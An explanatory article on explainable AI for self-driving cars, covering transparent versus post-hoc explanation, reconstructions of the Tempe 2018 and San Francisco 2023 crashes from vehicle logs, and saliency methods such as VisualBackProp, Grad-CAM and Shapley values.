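# Explaining autonomous systems: readable models and after-the-fact explanation in perception, decision and action

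## How autonomous systems work and what it means to explain them

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example; others include delivery robots, drones and some aircraft functions. These systems work in three stages: perception estimates what is around the machine, decision selects a response, and action carries it out through steering, brakes, rotors or motors. Many current systems do some or all of this with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. An engineer can inspect all of these numbers and still be unable to tell why a car braked.

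Research on this problem, usually called explainable AI (XAI), offers two remedies. A designer can build a part of the system so that people can read how it reaches its output, or leave that part opaque and use a separate procedure to explain the output afterwards. What either remedy can explain depends on what each stage receives and passes on, so it helps to follow one event through all three stages.

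### A pedestrian steps into the road

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's web page *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the board's preliminary findings that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

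Suppose a generic modular car, with a separate component for each stage, meets a similar scene at 17 mph (7.6 metres a second). The other figures here are invented.

Perception takes in camera images, distances from lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) and speeds from radar, and produces a list of objects. One entry might describe a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the car's path, moving left at 2 metres a second. A related task, localisation, compares sensor readings with a map to work out where the car is on the road.

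The decision stage receives the object list, the car's position and the route. It first predicts that in one second the pedestrian will be in the middle of the path and the car, if it holds its speed, will be 2.4 metres from her. The survey *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into layers. Mission planning selects the route and plays no part in this emergency. Behaviour planning selects the manoeuvre, here stopping in lane instead of swerving over the centre line. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car should follow, with a time for each.

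The action stage receives the trajectory but need not receive the label "pedestrian". Many times a second, a controller compares the car's position with the trajectory and adjusts the brakes and steering to reduce the difference. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it stops after about 6.4 metres, short of the girl.

Now let perception report her only when she is 5 metres away. Decision and action work exactly as before, and the car hits her at about 10 mph. Someone on the pavement sees a car that braked too late. Whether the delay arose in perception, in a slow decision or in weak brakes is visible only in a record of what passed between the stages. (Even a late report from perception need not be a fault, since a parked car may have hidden her until then.)

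### What there is to read between the stages

In a modular system that record is easy to get. Engineers can open the object list and the trajectory, which Kuznietsov and colleagues note makes the source of an error easier to trace. But later stages can't use anything the object list leaves out. Kapse (2026) observes in a narrative review, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, that object detectors typically pass on only a box around the object and a class label. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) reports that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the Santa Monica school. An object list can have a row for each of these but none for "school drop-off". In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss for the planner, which receives delayed or simplified summaries instead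 of the fuller sensor data.

An end-to-end model maps sensor data to planned motion without the hand-made summary, using one neural network or a chain of networks trained jointly. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, is a small example. According to Kapse, it took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through a layer of 29 hidden units, and output the curvature of the turn. All the information about the road that affected the steering had to pass through those 29 units. An engineer could read their values at any moment, but nobody had assigned any of them a meaning such as "pedestrian".

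Modern versions are far larger, and the term "end-to-end" now covers designs that differ in what people can inspect. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, describe "perception-free" models, which have no explicit perception output and compress camera images into a few scene tokens, lists of numbers learned only from the planning objective. Other models learn object detection or depth estimation as extra tasks, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes, so they also produce outputs that people can read. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many systems described this way keep much of their internal structure. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes how engineers train a system and does not specify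 its architecture.

Waymo's design, as described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), sits between the two types. Its components exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers without preset meanings), but they also produce objects, semantic attributes and elements of a road map. Engineers can check those objects against what was in the scene. However, a correct object list is not enough to establish why the car acted as it did, because the plan may also have been based on the embeddings. In a strictly modular car, information from the sensors reaches the planner only through the object list.

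Waymo also runs a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published by Waymo, presents this layer as an answer to the black-box problem. The layer may well stop a bad plan, but it does not explain how the plan was produced.

Tesla moved away from the modular approach. According to Understanding AI, the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that this approach had been "so much easier to debug", but that Tesla found it very hard to write human values into code.

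### Reading a model and questioning it afterwards

A model has *in-model transparency* if it is built so that people can read the quantities or rules that produce its output. For example, a car might follow a rule to brake hard if the distance to a pedestrian divided by the closing speed is under two seconds. For the girl at 10 metres, the result is 1.3 seconds, and the car brakes only because that is below the threshold. Anyone can also work out that the car would not have braked under this rule at 16 metres, where the result is 2.1 seconds. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that a system made entirely of readable parts may still be too big for an auditor to follow from input to output.

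A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure computes afterwards. Suppose a neural network receives a camera image of a girl and some parked cars, and outputs a brake command of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second program covers one patch of the image with grey, runs the network again, records the new command, and repeats this for each patch. Covering the girl lowers the command to 0.2, while covering the parked cars leaves it at 0.9. If the program colours each patch by the size of the drop, the result is a heat map, an image meant to show how much each region influenced the output. The network itself remains opaque. The procedure measures how the network responds to grey squares, which don't appear in real streets, so further argument is needed to establish why the network braked.

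The literature has no settled terms for these distinctions. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if a reasonably experienced user can understand its output and the causal process behind it. They call it explainable if it produces an explanation along with its output, whether or not the explanation matches that process. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) uses the two words interchangeably. Explanations that come directly from a readable model are often called "ante-hoc". A hybrid system uses in-model transparency for some parts and post-hoc explanation for others, or both for the same part.

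### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the system reached its decision. Suppose a network was trained on footage in which cars slowed down wherever a crossing guard stood in a bright vest. The car brakes near a school, and a text generator attached to the network prints "braking for child entering road". This explanation fits the scene and would satisfy a passenger, but it is wrong because the vest triggered the brakes. The same car might not brake for a child when no guard is nearby. A faithful explanation can also sound implausible. "Braking because of a yellow patch in the upper right of the image" sounds like a malfunction, but it would be more useful to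 an engineer because it identifies what triggered the brakes.

One can test which account is true with a *counterfactual*, a case in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same. Here, one could edit the girl out of the image, leave the guard in, and run the network again. If it still brakes, the printed reason is doubtful. Atakishiyev and colleagues frame the counterfactual as asking what would have to be different in the scene for the car to keep driving instead of stopping. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists "what would you do if Z?" in a table with "why did you do X?" and "why did you not do Y?", and a good answer to one of these questions may leave the other two open.

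Counterfactuals also need careful reading. If either the girl or the guard alone would have triggered the brakes, removing only one of them changes nothing, and a hasty reader may conclude that neither mattered.

### One output, the whole model, and whether the output was good

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as "The car braked because a pedestrian was 10 metres ahead and about to enter its path." A global explanation describes the model as a whole, such as "The car brakes for any pedestrian whom it expects in its path within two seconds." Generalising from local explanations to a global one is unreliable, because a thousand correct explanations from sunny mornings are no evidence of how the car behaves in rain at night. One shortcut to a global description is a surrogate, a simple readable model that imitates the complicated one, but Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that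 it is difficult to quantify how faithfully a surrogate represents the original.

Explaining how a system produced an output also differs from defending that output as good. Kuznietsov and colleagues call this defence justifiability. It requires a standard for what counts as good, but not an account of how the system computed the output.

Much of the public argument over the Santa Monica incident has been about justification. Waymo did give a short causal account, saying that the girl suddenly entered the road and the car braked hard. It also said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that under its own peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the braking was good, even if nobody at Waymo could tell what inside the network triggered it.

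NHTSA is also judging quality, but by a different standard, which is whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison appears to take the approach speed as given, whereas NHTSA's question includes whether 17 mph was right before the girl came into view. Explaining why the car was going 17 mph is a separate task. It would require establishing whether anything in the system represented the school, the hour or the guard, and whether the decision stage used that information.

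### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

Omeiza and colleagues sort the recipients of explanations into end users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. Atakishiyev and colleagues add car company executives. The five recipients below cover most practical demands for explanation. The times are approximate.

| Recipient | Time available | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days or weeks, before release | Which component caused the late braking, and what else will a repair change? |
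| Certifier | Months, before release | Under which conditions does the system brake for pedestrians, and where does it fail? |
| Supervisor | Seconds at most, during operation | Do I have to intervene now? |
| Passenger | During the ride or just after it | Why did we stop? |
| Investigator | Weeks to years, after the event | What did the system detect, when, and what did it do then? |

A single explanation cannot answer all of these questions, and adding detail does not help, because the detail a developer needs makes the explanation useless to somebody who has two seconds to take it in. A heat map of one camera frame may help a developer find a bug, but a certifier learns very little from it, because they have to judge conditions the car has not yet met. Expertise also matters. Omeiza and colleagues do not expect laypeople to understand even a readable model quickly, and suggest plain-language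 explanations for them.

The hardest person to explain a system to is the supervisor, who watches it and can intervene, such as a safety driver, a remote operator or a pilot. In a car at Level 3 of the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, the driver may do other things while the car drives but must be prepared to take over at any moment. In the worked example, the girl is 1.3 seconds away when she appears. Hardly anyone could read a sentence, judge it and brake in that time. An explanation for supervisors therefore has to come before the emergency and use terms they already know. It could be a display of what the car has and has not detected. Kenny and eight co-authors (2024) built a method of this sort, which ties the output of a neural planner to concepts that people recognise, and ran it on a real self-driving car.

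Remote supervisors have somewhat longer to respond, but errors still occur. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings reported in Land Line. The question did not include what the car's perception system had already found or what the car would do after either answer, though the agent may have had other information on screen.

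Passengers seldom have to act on an explanation, so one plain sentence is usually enough. Omeiza and colleagues want them to be able to ask for one "instantaneously" when the car does something undesirable. Passengers are the least able to check what they are told, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead them for a long time.

The Waymo car that collided with a student in Santa Monica had no passenger to inform because it had just dropped one off, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The event resembles the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. As Omeiza and colleagues retell it, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, nobody sees it, and investigators have to find out what happened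 from what the car can provide.

The Santa Monica investigators had more evidence, including video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself, but their work has still been slow. Waymo notified NHTSA on the day of the crash and filed its required report five days later. According to NHTSA's summary, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but according to NTSB's preliminary findings, released on 3 March, she stepped out of a car in a queue. On 20 April NTSB still listed the case as ongoing. Explaining in April what a car did in January requires the sensor data and software version from January, so the company has to decide before any crash what its cars will store.

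## Two self-driving car crashes reconstructed from their logs

Investigators could reconstruct two crashes in detail because the cars had stored what their software detected and predicted, as well as their speed and steering. One crash killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the other severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars used modular software, so their logs show much of what one stage passed to the next.

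### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash, largely from data the software had logged. The table shows how the software labelled the woman and what path it predicted for her.

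| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
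| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software's rules explain these seemingly erratic predictions. The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. As the woman walked across the road for more than four seconds, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, and until the last moment it predicted that each would stand still or travel along the next lane.

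At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency because avoiding a collision would take harder braking than its limits allowed. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But the car did not alert the driver until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also began a plan to slow down gradually. The system was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

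The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause mattered. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, immediate braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to less than 18 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, and removing the pause alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the software brake hard to make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With all these changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

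The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera facing her recorded her looking down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

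### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane. An empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was driving in that lane. It hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither report is fully independent. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and warned that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted in places.

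The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own trajectory. After the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The robotaxi sent its command half a second later, after detecting something in the road ahead.

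Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps switching its standard of comparison between a highly capable robot and an ordinary driver. Both sides accept the logged sequence but disagree about whether the driving was good enough.

The car's most harmful error came at the moment of contact. Its collision-detection software estimated the point of impact from its latest track of the woman, which put her in the wrong place. According to Koopman, the body of the car hid much of her from the lidar at such close range. The software therefore registered a collision with the side of the car, although the front had hit her and a wheel had run over her.

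For a collision of that kind, the software was set to make the car pull over (an "outermost lane stop") rather than make an emergency stop on the spot. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have counted as having pulled over. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the position and the car set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. Based on Exponent's account, the car would apparently have stayed still if either the software had classified the collision correctly or the map had been correct.

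The car stopped dragging the woman because of a wheel sensor reading. As her body resisted the car's movement, the rotation of the left rear wheel stopped matching that of the others. This put the car into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after impact, and it came to rest 3 seconds later. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have driven on for up to 30 metres. The software never recognised that a person was underneath. A side camera captured her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

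Exponent concluded that the car drove on because it had the pedestrian's position wrong, not because it had lost her label. The label was a plausible cause, since the software had classified her as a pedestrian only some of the time before the impact. But after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so a stable label would have led to the same manoeuvre. Koopman criticises the design. He argues that a car which has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should need a person's permission to move.

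The failures in the two crashes fall into these stages:

| Stage | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong and changing labels | Wrong position at impact; no recognition of the legs; mislabelled map edge |
| Decision | Earlier positions ignored after a new label; no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk; limits on emergency braking | No warning drawn from the likely collision between the Nissan and the woman; choice to pull over |
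| Action | No mechanical fault found | No hardware fault identified |
| Human supervision | Driver looking at her phone | Remote staff connected after the car had set off again |

The boundary between perception and decision is partly a matter of convention. Ignoring a tracked object's earlier positions could count as a perception failure, but in the Uber car it impaired the software's prediction of where the woman would go.

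### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day the company briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), NHTSA and other officials. According to the report Cruise released, its staff played or tried to play a full 45-second video, intending to let the "video speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA, and connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

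NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Koopman notes that the written reports Cruise filed with the agency one day and ten days after the crash both left out the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, while journalists received a version without the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It told NHTSA that the collision-detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. This is a specific causal explanation that an engineer can test. The data behind it had existed since the night of the crash, but the questions regulators could ask depended on what Cruise had drawn to their attention.

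### What the logs explained and what they left open

Both explanations come from the logs and need no heat map or surrogate model. In the Tempe case, a reader can trace how the label led to the predicted path, the path to the plan, and the plan to the absence of braking. Investigators could also check the safety driver's account against the log. She told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contained no interaction at that time.

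The record also led Uber to change its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. In the simulation, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation does not show which of them would have saved her.

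The logs do not show why the original software labelled her a vehicle, then a bicycle, and never a pedestrian. NTSB's report at one point attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalking. That explains the path the software predicted for her but not the label, since according to the report the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them a goal of crossing.

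The classifier may have mislabeled her because of the bicycle beside her, or because its training data had too few people pushing bicycles at night. A list of labels is not enough to tell which. An investigator would need the classifier itself and the stored sensor data, and would have to change parts of the scene to see whether the label changed. Such post-hoc explanation is useful even in a modular car.

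How far investigators can trust a log also depends on who supplied it. Uber provided the data summary and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the system: an NTSB investigator, a senior Uber employee and a director from Volvo. The investigators compared Uber's record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's recorders, and the two matched. But those recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and held nothing about what Uber's software had detected. They therefore provide independent support for the speeds but not for the labels, which rest on Uber's data. There is no sign that Uber altered the labels.

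An ordinary event recorder, which stores vehicle motion and the state of the airbags and seat belts, would have confirmed the Tempe car's speed but not shown why it failed to brake. To explain an autonomous system's behavior after an incident, investigators also need the sensor data, object tracks, predicted paths, planned trajectories, map and software version. The company must preserve these records unaltered and give investigators a way to replay them. European aviation guidance on AI includes recording requirements for similar reasons.

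Records of what people saw and said matter too. Koopman found no mention in the Cruise reports of a methodical procedure for preserving the vehicle configuration and communication logs, beyond a download of the car's data. Investigators could trace the car's wheel speeds to fractions of a second, but Fortune (2024) reported that they could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening.

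### Could a person have used the record in time?

The Tempe driver's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but a better display might not have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB's figures, a driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. The software first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, so a warning based on a predicted collision would have come too late for a full stop.

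A warning triggered by the changing labels could have come more than a second earlier. But it would have been useful only if such changes were rare on ordinary drives, and the NTSB's report doesn't say how often they occurred. Uber's worry about false alarms suggests that frequent warnings were a real risk, and drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

The Volvo already had a simpler warning system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. The automatic braking alone prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's walk, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. Exponent's analysis of the San Francisco crash used a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a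 driver who expects a hazard. A driver at the fast end of that range who heard Volvo's warning would have braked at about the same moment as the automatic system. A warning sound could therefore have helped if it had drawn the driver's eyes from her phone quickly enough, but she would not have had time to read why the software was unsure about an object.

In San Francisco, remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact and received slightly delayed video and audio. By then the car was already pulling over. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after impact, so the staff had about four seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene and act.

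If the car had stayed where it first stopped, the staff could have taken a minute to check every camera, including the one that showed the woman's legs. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

### The same investigation without an object list

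Suppose the Tempe car had used an end-to-end model that took in the same sensor data and produced only a trajectory. If the car stored its inputs and outputs, investigators would still have the lidar scans, speeds, planned trajectories and video of the driver. The NTSB could still reach the same probable cause, since that depends on where the driver was looking and how much time she had. Its findings about Uber's oversight of drivers would not change either. Investigators could also still read any braking rule that engineers had written outside the network.

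The investigators would lose the sequence of labels and predicted paths. They could see the woman in the lidar data and that the car did not plan to slow down for her. But they could not tell from the record whether the network had failed to detect her, had detected her but predicted that she would wait, or had predicted her path correctly but given it too little weight. All three failures could produce the same trajectory, and each would need a different repair.

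With the stored sensor data and an exact copy of the network, investigators could remove the bicycle from the scene, or move the woman forward by a metre, and compare the new trajectories with the original. If the car braked once the bicycle was gone, the bicycle would be a likely factor, though the network might also be reacting to the gap left in the lidar scan. Investigators would need much more help from the company, because they would have to run its model as well as read its log.

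Explaining the labels in the real Tempe car would require much the same experiment, but the object list had already narrowed the search from the whole driving system to one classifier and a few rules for what the system did with its output.

In San Francisco, investigators could have lost more information if a single network had also controlled the car after a collision. The record would show the car stopping and setting off again, with no entry for "side collision" or a rejected stopping place. An investigator who did not already suspect the map would have had little reason to check how it labelled the edge of that lane. An end-to-end planner that also produced readable detections and predictions would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

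## Perception: heat maps for a network that steers from camera images

The first version of PilotNet, an experimental system that the chipmaker NVIDIA began building in 2015, took in one image from a front camera and output one number, the steering command. It produced no detections that a person could read, so its engineers relied on after-the-fact explanation. In 2017 they published heat maps of the image regions that, by their account, determined the steering.

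### One image in, one number out

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each filter's responses form a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that keeps the rough layout of the image. In the last three layers, every unit receives every value from the layer before, so the layout is lost. The output is 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, so a bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02 and a straight road gives 0. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that the network has 250,000 adjustable numbers.

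NVIDIA trained the network on images from human driving, each paired with the driver's steering at that moment. It added altered images that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back. Nobody labelled objects such as lane lines or parked cars. The engineers designed the convolutional layers to extract features and the final three layers to act as a controller, but they note that there is no hard boundary between the two because all the layers are trained together. A heat map of the network's output therefore reflects both perception and decision.

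### How the heat map is made

The method, VisualBackProp, uses the activations that the network has already computed for the image. Deep feature maps should hold mostly information that matters to the output, but they are coarse. Shallow ones are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. The method multiplies them together:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one map.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map one layer nearer the image.
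3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
4. Enlarge the product to the size of the next map towards the image, and multiply again.
5. Repeat until the result is as large as the input image.
6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay them over the photograph.

A spot on the heat map stays bright only if it is bright in every layer. In a hypothetical example, a lane marking that scores 0.8 in both a shallow and a deep layer has a final score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while foliage that scores 0.8 in the shallow layer and 0.05 in the deep one has a final score of 0.04.

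In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) found that their method took 2.0 milliseconds to produce a heat map, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. VisualBackProp was fast enough to run live on a monitor in the test car.

The published maps look sensible. They highlight lane lines, the grass at the edge of a road and, on a street without markings, the lower parts of parked cars. They leave out a crosswalk line that runs across the direction of travel. One map highlights a half-hidden construction vehicle, a kind of object the team believed was absent from the training data.

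The maps are plausible, but the mathematical case for their faithfulness covers only part of the network. The 2016 paper's proof concerns how much each pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer, and the calculation leaves out the three layers that turn those activations into a steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that, for this reason, it is difficult to say the map really shows what contributed to the output. If an engineer replaced the weights in those three layers with random numbers, PilotNet would steer nonsensically, but the heat map for any given image would stay the same.

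### Shifting the highlighted pixels

The 2017 paper's main experiment measures how changes to the image affect steering. Bojarski and colleagues split each image into two parts. One contained every pixel above a brightness threshold in the heat map, plus a 30-pixel border, and the other contained the background. They then made three kinds of altered image by shifting the highlighted part, the background or the whole picture sideways. They ran PilotNet on each and took the median change in its steering output, 1/r, over 200 images at each shift distance.

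Sliding the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance they moved, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole image. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contain most of the information PilotNet used to steer.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the heat map itself. The team chose the 30-pixel border by trial, and a wider border moves more of the surrounding road along with the highlighted objects. The paper also reports no comparison with another kind of map. Lane lines and kerbs are strong edges, so a simple edge filter might have selected much the same pixels and passed the same test. Because everything highlighted moved together, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of a lane line from that of a parked car beside it.

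### Maps from gradients

Later methods bring the output into the calculation. The gradient of an output with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients to decide how much each feature map counts. For an output $y$ and the feature map $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, usually the last, they compute a weight

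$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the positions in the map and $Z$ is the number of positions. The heat map is then

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A place where their activations are 2 and 1 scores 0.8. A place where they are 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which becomes 0.

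Selvaraju and colleagues developed the method mainly for networks that name what is in a picture. They drop negative values because those pixels probably belong to another category, but a steering command has no other categories. If positive numbers mean a turn to the right, the formula removes the pixels that favored a left turn, and an engineer would have to run it again with the sign reversed to see them.

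The gradient passes through the layers that VisualBackProp leaves out, so changes in those layers do alter the map. However, the map is only as fine as the feature maps, which were 14 by 14 cells in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. To sharpen it, they multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values as it goes. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes. If a brake command is already at its maximum, slightly altering a pedestrian's pixels may do nothing, even though removing her would release the brakes.

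### Dividing a braking score between two objects

Shapley values deal with removal directly. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the objects in a scene, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the objects in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ objects in the full set $N$, the share of object $i$ is

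$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when object $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the objects to an empty scene.

In this example, a network outputs a braking score between 0 and 1 for a street scene with a girl and a crossing guard. The scores are invented.

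| Visible objects | Braking score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Girl only | 0.7 |
| Guard only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The girl adds 0.6 if she comes first and 0.4 if she comes second, so her share is the average, 0.5. The guard adds 0.4 if first and 0.2 if second, so the guard's share is 0.3. The shares sum to 0.8, the difference between the full scene and the empty one. Removing one object at a time from the full scene would credit the girl with 0.4 and the guard with 0.2, leaving 0.2 unexplained.

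The Shapley method helps most when either object alone is enough to stop the car, because removing just one of them is then misleading. If the score is 0.9 with the girl, the guard or both, and 0.1 with neither, removing one object doesn't change the score, but the Shapley method gives each of them 0.4.

However, the number of combinations doubles with every object, and a scene with 20 objects has more than a million. Practical methods therefore estimate the shares from a sample of combinations. Somebody also has to decide what to put in the girl's place when she is removed from the image. A black patch, a grey patch and painted-in pavement can give different scores, and so different explanations.

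### Random weights and deleted pixels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the original network should change.

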